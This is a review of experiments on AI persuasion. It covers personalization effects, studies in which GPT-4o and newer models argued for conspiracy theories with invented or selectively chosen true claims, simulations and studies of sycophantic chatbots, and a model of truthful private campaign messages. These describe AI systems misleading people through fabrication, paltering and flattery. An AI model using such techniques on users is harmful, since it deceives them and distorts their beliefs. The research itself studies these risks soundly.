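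This study compares an ad tailored to the reader with one tailored to the opposite kind of person. It doesn't include a generic ad, so it can't show whether tailored ads are more persuasive than generic ones. It also measures which ad people judge more persuasive, which may not be the one that changes what they do.

Matz and colleagues used stricter tests in later studies. When each participant saw all the iPhone ads one at a time, someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average was willing to pay $33 more for the phone in the ad aimed at extraverts. In the strictest test, 320 people each saw just one iPhone ad and one political speech about climate action. They rated messages that fitted them as more persuasive, but the fit had no significant effect on how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

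The last study did include generic ads. The researchers had personality scores for 297 people and asked ChatGPT to write each of them an ad for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers, based on the person's most unusual trait. For some participants, they requested a sneaker ad for "a person who is disorganized and careless" and told ChatGPT not to mention those traits. ChatGPT also wrote five generic ads for each product from a one-line request for a short ad, and the researchers randomly assigned one of the five to each participant. Matz and colleagues present this study as further evidence for personalization. But they did not look for the generic ad that worked best, so their generic ads were probably weaker than the generic message in the savings example, which was the best available.

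In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) matched political ads to people's personalities. According to Salvi and colleagues' summary, the tailored ads were slightly more persuasive than generic ones.

### Tests against a generic message

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used a stronger baseline. One group read an argument of about 200 words that GPT-4 wrote after being told it was a political persuasion expert and asked to persuade a person to agree with a given position. Another group read an argument that GPT-4 had tailored to them using between one and nine facts, such as their age, occupation, religion and party. A third group read an argument tailored to incorrect facts about them, and a control group read nothing. The 8,587 participants,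 all in the United States, then answered five questions about the position. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of message raised support compared with no message.

| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to wrong facts | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
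| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, the generic message did slightly better than the tailored one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.226). On China and NATO, the generic message's advantage was statistically significant.

The NATO row also shows why comparing a matched message only with a mismatched one can mislead. Messages that fitted the reader moved people nearly 5 points further than messages that fitted somebody else, which would have counted as a success for personalization in an experiment without a generic message. But the generic message moved people almost 3 points further than the matched messages did.

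More information about the reader didn't make messages more persuasive either. Each additional fact added 0.13 points on average, which is indistinguishable from zero, and messages based on nine facts did no better than messages based on one. Readers noticed the tailoring slightly. When a message was tailored to them, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to say it would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves.

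Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument for a position may depend little on the reader's traits. GPT-4 may also be wrong about what people of a given age, religion and party believe. Or it may know each group's typical view but treat every member as typical, which could put off those who are not. In the savings example, the last two explanations correspond to an assistant that knows a customer's age but still picks the wrong fact.

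Teeny and Matz, who worked on the ad studies, warned in a letter against treating the result as proof that AI can't improve personalized persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and said in the original paper that their result might be a lower bound on what such models can do.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion in one of four ways:

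- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and politics
- a six-turn chat in which it argued its case directly
- a six-turn chat in which it drew out the participant's own reasons for reconsidering

Nearly all of these moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. The generic message, the tailored message and the direct chat did about equally well, and the chat that drew out people's own reasons was often the weakest. Argyle and colleagues had expected that chat to do best and the generic message to do worst. They calculate that they would have detected differences larger than about 1.5 points.

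Argyle and colleagues also found that GPT-4's tailored messages were recognisably different texts from the generic ones. But when they had a model summarise each text's main argument in one sentence, the summaries overlapped strongly. GPT-4 gave different people much the same reasons in different words. The researchers intended this, because they were testing the form of the message and not its content. Their null result therefore applies to tailored wording, and is much weaker evidence about a speaker who picks different facts for different listeners, as the bank's assistant does.

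### A small gain in the largest experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. People chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured each model's effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

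The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. First, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written explanation of it. Second, they trained the model further on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details. Third, they used a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. The chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In the personalized version, the reward model also had the participant's details.

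Averaged over all these methods, personalization added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Without it, the conversations moved people 8.5 points, so the gain was about 5% of that. No single method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. The effect is therefore real but small, and Hackenburg and colleagues found several larger ones:

- Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, a 27% increase.
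- Post-training, the further training that a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text, increased persuasion by up to 51%.
- Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.
- Ten times more computing power in the original training went with a gain of about 1.6 points.

The ordinary reward model wasn't given personal details, but it made its predictions from the conversation so far, including whatever the participant had already said. In the terms of the savings example, it was a listener model choosing among candidate statements. It added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 in open models, but an average of only 0.6 in the leading commercial models. The experiment doesn't show that the reward model picked replies to suit the individual, since it may have picked replies that work well on almost anyone.

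### More facts, and less accurate ones

The researchers also counted information density, the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Across the eight prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The gain from personalization was about the same as the gain associated with one and a half extra claims. Information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion among all the versions the researchers tested, and 75% among the commercial models. Instructions based on psychological theories did less well. For instance, telling the model to reframe the issue in terms of moral values worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive.

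This fits the savings example, where telling both customers all three favourable facts worked better than tailoring a single fact to each. A chatbot that can make 25 claims in nine minutes has less need to predict which of them will matter to the reader. This may also explain why GPT-4 seemed to gain more from personal data in the debates, where it could write only a sentence or two at a time.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, with access to web search, rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample, with a correlation of 0.84. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50 out of 100, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

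| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o in place of the older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Open models trained to copy persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B told to use made-up information | −0.7 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |

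The instruction to concentrate on facts also reduced accuracy. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this instruction, and 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims and 78% accuracy with other instructions.

Evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that falsehoods are more likely a side effect of these models making so many claims than the reason they persuade better. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they also found no evidence that more inaccurate claims went with more persuasion.

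They also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they disagreed to begin with. It would make about 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in an average conversation. That is about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five. If persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims, a model that made only accurate claims could keep much of its persuasive power. Ratings of individual claims would not reveal whether the model had picked them to favour one side.

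### Why the results differ

As the savings example showed, personalization can help only if people respond differently to the same message. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research in which political messages persuade people of different backgrounds about equally, and Argyle and colleagues found the same among participants with different starting opinions. Tailoring could matter more for savings accounts than for politics, because whether someone should open an account depends much more on their circumstances, but none of these experiments tested that.

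The method of tailoring also matters. Most of these researchers gave a model a list of a person's traits and relied on it to predict what would appeal to them. Hackenburg and Margetts describe an earlier study by Tappin and others that found an advantage for microtargeting, although only on some issues. Argyle and colleagues explain that Tappin's team tested messages in advance and used machine learning to work out which ones were more persuasive to which groups, so the tailoring was based on how similar people had responded.

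Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models the participants' own reasons for their opinions, which ought to be more useful than knowing participants' ages, but the gain was still below 1 point. Newer models might use the same information better. None of the models in these experiments is more recent than spring 2025, and GPT-5 was much better at causing false beliefs than the models Slater and colleagues compared it with.

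Some of these results only seem to disagree, because small experiments can't detect small effects. If people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5 points. To detect a gain of 0.43 points, it needs about 34,000. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring lowered persuasion by 1.4 points, but judging from their P value, the uncertainty is about 2.2 points either way, so a gain of 0.4 is possible. Argyle and colleagues could not have detected such a gain, and the debates with GPT-4 are also consistent with a very small one. A gain of about half a point in political persuasion would therefore fit all four sets of results.

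Pooled results don't yet settle whether personalization makes language models more persuasive. In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people (a non-significant 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models). But only one of their 12 estimates comes from a personalized condition, the informed GPT-4 in the debates, and it again compares the model with human opponents. The results also varied a great deal between studies. The type of model, the topic and the conversation format together explained 82% of the variation, but with only 12 estimates, that fit could be partly due to chance.

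### The "generic" chat is already personal

People say what they think during a conversation, so a model can respond to their views even without any personal data. In the debates, GPT-4 answered its opponent's arguments in every condition. In the British experiments, participants in the "non-personalized" conversations could explain their opinions in their first reply, which gave the model much the same information that the researchers gave the personalized models in advance. These comparisons therefore measure what a model gains from having information about the listener in advance, rather than what it gains from having a listener model at all.

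One way to estimate the second quantity is to compare a conversation with a single message that the listener can't answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this with 200-word messages. GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points with a message and 2.9 points more in conversation. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. If all of the extra effect came from adapting to the listener, personalization in this broader sense would add seven or eight times as much as the 0.43 points. But a conversation also takes longer and has room for more claims, and either could explain the difference.

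Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for conversation. GPT-4 was also given the participant's background in the direct chat, so that condition combined both kinds of adaptation, but it still did no better than one generic message. The experiments had enough participants to detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so sample size doesn't explain why they didn't find a 3-point effect. The chats may have been too short, or the model and instructions may have been less suited to conversation.

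A cleaner design would hold the amount of information constant. For example, researchers could compare replies a model wrote for one participant with equally long replies it wrote for someone else with the same starting opinion. Hackenburg and Margetts made a version of this comparison with single messages, tailoring some to correct facts about the reader and others to wrong ones. The correctly tailored messages moved people 1.7 points more, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.152).

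### Telling people that a message is tailored

In the models of suspicious listeners, customers who know that a seller has studied them discount what the seller says. Experiments with warnings suggest that people don't do this reliably. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies of political ads matched to people's personalities. Some participants saw a popup warning about possible microtargeting, but the targeted ads were still more persuasive.

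Matz and colleagues found something similar with their iPhone ads. They divided 471 participants into three groups and told the first nothing, the second that an AI had written the ads, and the third that the AI had also tailored them to particular personalities. The preference for ads that matched people's own personalities was about equally strong in all three groups, although the study could have missed a moderate difference.

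Neither result contradicts the theory. The wary customer in Hoffmann and colleagues' model knows how the seller picks what to show. A popup that mentions microtargeting doesn't reveal what the ad left out, or even that it left anything out. Someone who reads the popup may become more cautious in general without knowing which belief to adjust or by how much.

### Opinions without a right answer

Almost none of these experiments can show whether personalization leaves people with less accurate beliefs, mainly because of their topics. Salvi and colleagues picked questions that people can argue from either side without research, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. They rejected the question of whether human activity is the main cause of global climate change because it would require data. When someone's agreement with keeping the penny goes from 2 to 4, no one can tell from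 the score whether they are now further from the truth. The same is true of most opinions about immigration or sanctions, and of how persuasive an iPhone ad seems.

These experiments also didn't control whether the AI's claims were true. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum persuasiveness and to try to pass as human, but their instructions did not mention accuracy. The instructions in *Tailored Truths* (2025) told an AI agent to use a person's demographics, personality and earlier arguments to work out what would change their mind, and said it could make up data and statistics if necessary. If a system told both to personalize and that it may fabricate changes someone's mind, the result doesn't show whether it would have succeeded by choosing among true statements.

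Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues rated the accuracy of the claims, which most researchers don't do. But accuracy ratings can't detect a misleading selection of true claims. Fact-checkers would rate all three of the bank assistant's favourable facts about the savings product as accurate, yet a customer who heard them would be 86% sure that an unsuitable product was suitable.

To test whether personalization makes true statements more misleading, researchers would need a question with a known answer and a fixed set of true facts. One group would see the selection of facts that works best on average, and another would see selections tailored to each person. The researchers would then compare how far each group ended up from the right answer. The studies that Hölbling and colleagues combined include one experiment on quiz questions, which have right answers, but the model in that experiment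 had no personal information about the people it was trying to persuade.

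## How far can a model mislead when every statement must be true?

Conspiracy theories suit such a test better than questions about immigration or the penny, because most are false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 American adults discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. In one experiment, they also gave it a truth constraint, a rule to use only accurate statements.

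### The conspiracy experiments

Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, such as that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, and gave reasons for half believing it. They rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to the chat. The chat opened with the participant's description of the theory and typically lasted about five minutes, after which the participant rated the theory again. The researchers also ran the theories through an AI fact-checker with web access, which rated 91% of them false and 2% true, so a rise in belief nearly always took a person further from the truth.

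The first three experiments all used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The first used a copy with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard model. Both had permission to invent evidence. In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to persuade people but always use accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and the share of the model's supporting claims that the researchers counted as false because the fact-checker scored them below 40 out of 100.

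| Version of GPT-4o | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, may invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, may invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | +4.55 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Removing the safeguards made little difference, because the standard model already argued for the theory in 97% of conversations. Requiring every statement to be true cut the rise in belief in the theory by about 60%, but barely changed the effect of arguing against it.

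The 4.55-point rise understates how far the model misled people, because the same model under the same rule could lower belief by 11 points. The two groups in the third experiment ended up about 15 points apart, though nearly all the claims either group read were accurate.

### Refusals and weaker arguments

The truth constraint reduced GPT-4o's average effect on belief in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where the researchers told it to argue for the theory, it didn't. In these conversations, it often began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. In the other 85.2%, it argued for the theory and raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's effect. The weighted average is 0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4, or about 4.3 points, close to the 4.55 the researchers measured.

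By this arithmetic, weaker arguments reduced the effect from 11.9 points to about 7.6, and refusals reduced it further to 4.55. Weaker arguments therefore mattered slightly more, although Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to refusals.

The 64% may be too high for a typical conspiracy theory. GPT-4o probably refused most often when it could find few true facts in a theory's favour, so the theories it did argue for would then be the ones easiest to support with true facts. The 64% also compares participants in two separate experiments, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. The age gap probably matters little, since age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed and arguing against a theory had about the same effect in both experiments. The researchers did not separately preregister the third experiment, and they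 label all its results exploratory.

### Were the statements true?

A conversation in the third experiment contained about 12 checkable claims relevant to the theory. If 5.9% were false, most people read one false claim or none. A single false claim could still have persuaded them, so the researchers looked at the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy. Belief still rose there, by 5.1 points with the truth constraint and 11.5 without it. This comparison is weaker than a randomized one, because a partly true theory gives a model a larger number of accurate claims to make and may also be easier to believe.

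Costello and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was paltering, by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context and putting true claims side by side so that they seemed to imply something false. Their evidence is that belief still rose after nearly all the false claims had gone. For example, someone arguing that NASA faked the Moon landings can truthfully say that NASA erased its original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, without mentioning that other recordings survive. The fact-checker could not detect paltering because it scored claims one at a time.

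The third experiment doesn't set an upper limit on how far true statements can mislead. GPT-4o had instructions to aim for logical as well as factual accuracy, which is stricter than literal truth. A company that only wanted every sentence to pass a fact-check could leave out the logical accuracy requirement, and might get a more misleading chatbot.

### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four models from different companies. The researchers gave the models the same permission to invent evidence as in the first two experiments, so any restraint came from the models' own training.

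| Model told to argue for the theory | Argued for it | Average change in belief | False claims in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. Among the other three models, Claude had the largest persuasive effect, although its share of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini. The models differ in many other ways, but this result fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that telling a model to make things up did not help it persuade.

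The researchers did not test the truth constraint on any of these models. If Claude kept 64% of its effect under the constraint, as GPT-4o did, it would raise belief by about 15 points using mostly accurate claims. This is only a guess, because a newer model might refuse more often or might supply many more true facts that seem to support a theory.

### Who moved

The researchers pooled conversations from all four experiments, keeping only those in which the model did as instructed, and used machine learning to find which traits predicted how much a person's belief could be shifted. They estimated a swing for each person, which is the rise in belief when a model argues for the theory plus the fall when it argues against it. The swing averaged 17.5 points in the quarter of people who were hardest to shift and 39.1 points in the easiest quarter.

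Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictors of the swing. Each standard deviation of trust in AI was associated with a swing 5.4 points larger, and each standard deviation of AI use with one 4.2 points smaller. More educated people had slightly smaller swings. Political identification, conservatism, religiosity, race and age did not reliably predict the swing. It also varied greatly by theory, at 38.7 points for the 9/11 theory and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, the American air base in stories about aliens.

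Age and party, which campaigns usually have on record, did not help predict whose views would shift. Trust in AI did, and it is one of the attributes that Holmov and colleagues recovered from the internals of models that had read ordinary conversations. But knowing that someone trusts AI mainly helps a speaker decide whom to approach, not which true fact to use.

Participants didn't seem to notice that the model was slanting its case. In the first two experiments, people it had argued into a theory rated it about as unbiased as people it had argued out of one did, but they rated its arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information.

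### Corrections

After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the whole conversation, including the first model's instructions, and rebutted each false claim. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below. One participant was initially 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, 99% sure after the standard GPT-4o had argued for the theory with invented evidence, and 10% sure after the correction.

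More than a fifth of the claims in those two experiments were false, which gave the correcting model many claims to rebut. A model that misleads with true facts would make few or no false claims, so a correction would have to supply what it left out. The participants also got their corrections immediately, from a system that had exact information about the first one's goal. Someone using a misleading assistant at home would not get that kind of correction.

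The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. When a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it dropped by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by only about 9 points, and neither rise was quite significant, although both models had raised private belief by more than 20 points. People who acquire a false belief this way may therefore seldom express it in public.

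None of the four experiments varied personalization. Every chat began with the participant's own reasons, and the model responded to whatever they wrote next. The results show that a model can mislead with mostly true statements, but not how much personalization helped, because the researchers did not compare these chats with the same fixed argument for everyone.

### The factual sycophant

A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with its users. A factual sycophant is a simulated chatbot that says only true things but picks those that best support what the user already thinks. Its only model of the listener is the opinion the user has just voiced. Researchers devised it to find out how extended chats with agreeable chatbots could leave people certain of outlandish ideas, and whether this could happen to a user who reasons perfectly.

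In their model, one of two possible views is true and the other is false. The user starts out 50% sure of each, and the interaction proceeds in rounds.

1. The user voices one of the views.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each one independently favours the true view with probability 3/5 and the false view with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one of the two facts. If it is being sycophantic, it picks one that favours the view the user voiced, provided there is one.
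4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot picked the fact at random.

A conversation lasts 100 rounds. The researchers counted how often the user became almost certain of the false view.

Suppose the user keeps voicing the false view. An impartial chatbot, which picks a fact at random, would report one that favours that view in 40% of rounds. The factual sycophant would do so in 64% of rounds, because it fails only when both facts favour the true view, which happens in 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, the impartial chatbot would give this user an average of 20 more facts for the true view than for the false one, while the factual sycophant would give an average of 28 more for the false view.

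Each fact has a likelihood ratio of (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, so the user's belief depends only on how many more facts they have heard for one side than for the other. To pass 99% confidence in the false view, the user needs to hear twelve more facts for it than against it, which gives odds of 1.5¹² to 1, or about 130 to 1. At a net gain of 0.28 facts a round, that takes about 43 rounds on average. The chatbot has said nothing false, and the user's only mistake is to treat the facts as random when the chatbot chose them.

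Few people would repeat a view 100 times while unsure of it. Suppose instead that the user voices each view in proportion to how strongly they believe it, so that someone who is 60% sure of the false view voices it in 60% of rounds. The sycophant then also supports the true view, because it finds a supporting fact in 84% of the rounds in which the user voices that view. If the user is exactly undecided, the sycophancy has no net effect, and the chatbot's facts favor the truth as much as an impartial chatbot's do. The facts favor the false view only when the user is more than about 71% sure of it.

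Chance therefore matters a lot early on. A user who happens to hear a few misleading facts at the start voices the false view more often, gets more support for it and may never return to the true view. With these numbers, and given enough rounds, about 15% of users would at some point be more than 99% sure of the false view, compared with less than 1% with an impartial chatbot. Most users of the factual sycophant still end up believing the truth, but more firmly than the evidence justifies.

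The simulations also include chatbots that are sycophantic in some rounds and impartial in the rest. Even when a chatbot was sycophantic in only a tenth of rounds, significantly more of the trusting users became almost certain of the false view than when it was always impartial. Among these users, though, a sycophant limited to true statements did less damage than one that could make up facts.

### When the user suspects flattery

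The researchers then simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot might be sycophantic but not how often. This user starts by treating every rate of sycophancy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and updates that estimate along with their belief about the facts. Informed users became almost certain of the false view much less often than trusting ones. They still did so more often with a factual sycophant than with an impartial chatbot, and the difference was significant once the chatbot was sycophantic in at least 20% of rounds.

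For informed users, selected truths were more misleading than fabrications. A chatbot that invents facts to please the user became less dangerous once it did so in at least 60% of rounds, because users noticed that it always agreed with them and stopped relying on it. The researchers suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect statistically when the chatbot can only choose among real facts. The numbers in the example support this. A chatbot that always fabricates supports the user in every round. When the user voices the false view, a chatbot that always selects real facts to please them still contradicts them more than a third of the time, so it looks fairly independent.

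A second reason may be that a factual sycophant's replies still carry some information, so an informed user's belief keeps moving, sometimes in the wrong direction. An informed user who has caught a fabricator can learn nothing more from it, so their belief stays near 50%.

Knowing the chatbot's exact habits would protect the user. Suppose the user voices the false view and knows that the chatbot always looks for a supporting fact. It would find one 84% of the time if the view were true and 64% if it were false, so a supporting fact has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 in favour of the view. A contradicting fact has a ratio of 2.25 against it, because the chatbot presents one only when it has no supporting fact. With these weights, the user's belief drifts towards the truth on average. The informed user goes wrong because they have to estimate the chatbot's habits from the same replies they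 use to learn about the world.

### Do people behave like the simulated user?

The model may understate what a real sycophant could do, because the simulated one has only two facts to choose from in each round. With five it could support the false view in 92% of rounds, and with ten in 99%. The model may also overstate the sycophant's influence, because the simulated user never hears from anyone else, stays for 100 rounds and treats every fact as new and equally important.

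Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar situation on 557 people. The participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another set. Someone who guessed that the numbers go up by two might see 8, 10, 12, which follows the rule but also fits the wrong guess. The researchers varied how the chatbot picked its examples.

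| How the chatbot picked its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot in the first three rows gave only valid examples, so the experiment varies whether the speaker uses the listener's belief while keeping the statements true. People who saw examples that fitted their guess grew more confident, even though more than 90% of them were wrong. People did about as badly with the chatbot that had no instructions, so it did not need to be told to flatter them. The difference in discovery between the first two rows is not statistically significant. In the random group, 16% of people gave no final confidence rating,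 compared with 2% in the first group, which may distort the comparison between the two groups.

However, the experiment did not test a single set of examples chosen to mislead people in general. Many people who see 2, 4, 6 guess that the numbers go up by two, so a chatbot that showed everyone 8, 10, 12 would probably mislead most of them without reading their guesses. Batista and Griffiths therefore show that true examples chosen to fit a person's belief mislead more than true examples chosen at random, but not that they mislead more than the best fixed set would.

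A larger experiment gives a more reassuring result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 American adults make decisions on ten tasks each, drawn from 30 that included investing, splitting money with a stranger and working out a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first chatted with an AI for up to four minutes. The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who chatted with it moved away from their initial leaning, and the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On tasks with a right answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chats would push people further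 apart.

The 62% is almost the same as the 64% of facts that moves the simulated user towards the false view. Real people may have gone the other way because they already knew the reasons for their own leaning, so that a supporting argument added little while an opposing one may have been new to them. The simulated user gives both kinds of argument equal weight. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise think that the chatbot offered enough neglected considerations and useful facts to outweigh its flattery. The three-minute conversations were also much shorter than the simulated ones, and the chatbot had no instruction to mislead or to say only true things.

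More flattery weakened the benefit. When the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, it became far more one-sided and did less to move them away from that leaning, but it still didn't push them further towards it than no chat did. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, in which brief chats with agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain. The paper attributes this effect to the one-sided presentation of facts, and people's enjoyment of the chats to validation. But as Conlon and Schwardmann note, models with no special instructions had no effect on attitudes in those experiments. The harm seems to depend on how much of the other side a chatbot leaves out.

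*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses logs of long conversations between chatbots and people who had developed delusions, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and people in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the person, which supports the feedback loop in the simulations. But the chatbots were free to say false things, and because the study selected people who had become deluded, it can't measure how often such conversations lead to delusion.

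Two other recent experiments cover part of what a full test would need, but neither compares the best generic selection of true facts with a selection tailored to each person. *Just the Facts* (2026) compares a three-round conversation with GPT-5.2 about a conspiracy theory, a single message tailored to the participant's own reasons, and a chat about something unrelated. It has no generic message, so it can't isolate the effect of tailoring. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) varies both how biased an AI's information is and how sycophantic the AI is. It measures people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, and there is no right answer to whether that is a good policy.

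True statements can also mislead AI systems that read on people's behalf. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that most of the models they tested usually accepted unsupported rumours after reading a misleading arrangement of truthful posts.

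## What changes when one system addresses millions of people?

Almost every experiment so far measured how one person reacted to one message or conversation. In the largest, personalization added less than half a point to persuasion. A system that talks privately with a large share of the public could have effects that such experiments can't detect. It can tell opposing groups different things and learn from millions of reactions. Small effects on each person also add up over many people, and any slant in the system reaches all of its users.

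### Private messages to opposing voters

Political campaigns tailored their messages long before chatbots existed. In 1960, John F. Kennedy's campaign gave African American churches two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) proves that private messages can win an election that no public message could win, even if every message is true.

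In Titova's model, policies lie on a line from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), and the current policy is at 0. A challenger offers a policy x that only he knows, and voters start out thinking that every position is equally likely. A voter whose ideal policy is v gets this gain from choosing the challenger over the current policy:

gain = −x² + 2vx

Suppose left-wing voters have their ideal at −0.2 and right-wing voters at 0.4. If they knew x, left-wing voters would choose the challenger when x was between −0.4 and 0, and right-wing voters when it was between 0 and 0.8. Suppose each group makes up 45% of the electorate, and the other 10% want no change and always vote against him. He then needs votes from both groups to win.

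The challenger can be as vague as he likes but can't say anything false. For example, he can say that his policy x is between −0.5 and 0 if x is −0.1, but not if x is 0.1.

When he makes one public statement, all voters end up with the same belief about x. If m is the average policy they expect and s is the average value of x², left-wing voters choose him only if −s − 0.4m ≥ 0, so m has to be negative. Right-wing voters choose him only if −s + 0.8m ≥ 0, so m has to be positive. No belief satisfies both groups unless everyone is certain that x is exactly 0, so his chance of winning is zero.

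In private, he can say one thing to each group whenever it is true:

| Group | What the challenger tells them | m | s | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing voters | My policy is between −0.4 and 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Right-wing voters | My policy is between −0.4 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |

Both groups just break even, which in the model is enough for them to approve. The challenger wins whenever both messages are true, which is when x is between −0.4 and 0.2. That range covers 0.6 units of a line 2 units long, so he wins 30% of the time. Titova proves he can't do better.

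In nearly all of these wins, one group voted for a policy it would have rejected had it known x. When x is −0.3, left-wing voters get a policy they like, but right-wing voters have helped elect someone well to the left of the current policy. The challenger misled the right-wing voters, because he could have told them x.

The voters know how the challenger chooses his messages and allow for it. In the story of the sellers, that kind of suspicion made the sellers reveal their grades. It doesn't make the challenger reveal everything, because he only needs a yes vote. He can mix policies a group would like with some it wouldn't, up to the point where voting yes is barely worthwhile. His strategy also depends on the facts being checkable. Titova points out that a candidate who could claim anything without proof would gain nothing from private messages in such an election.

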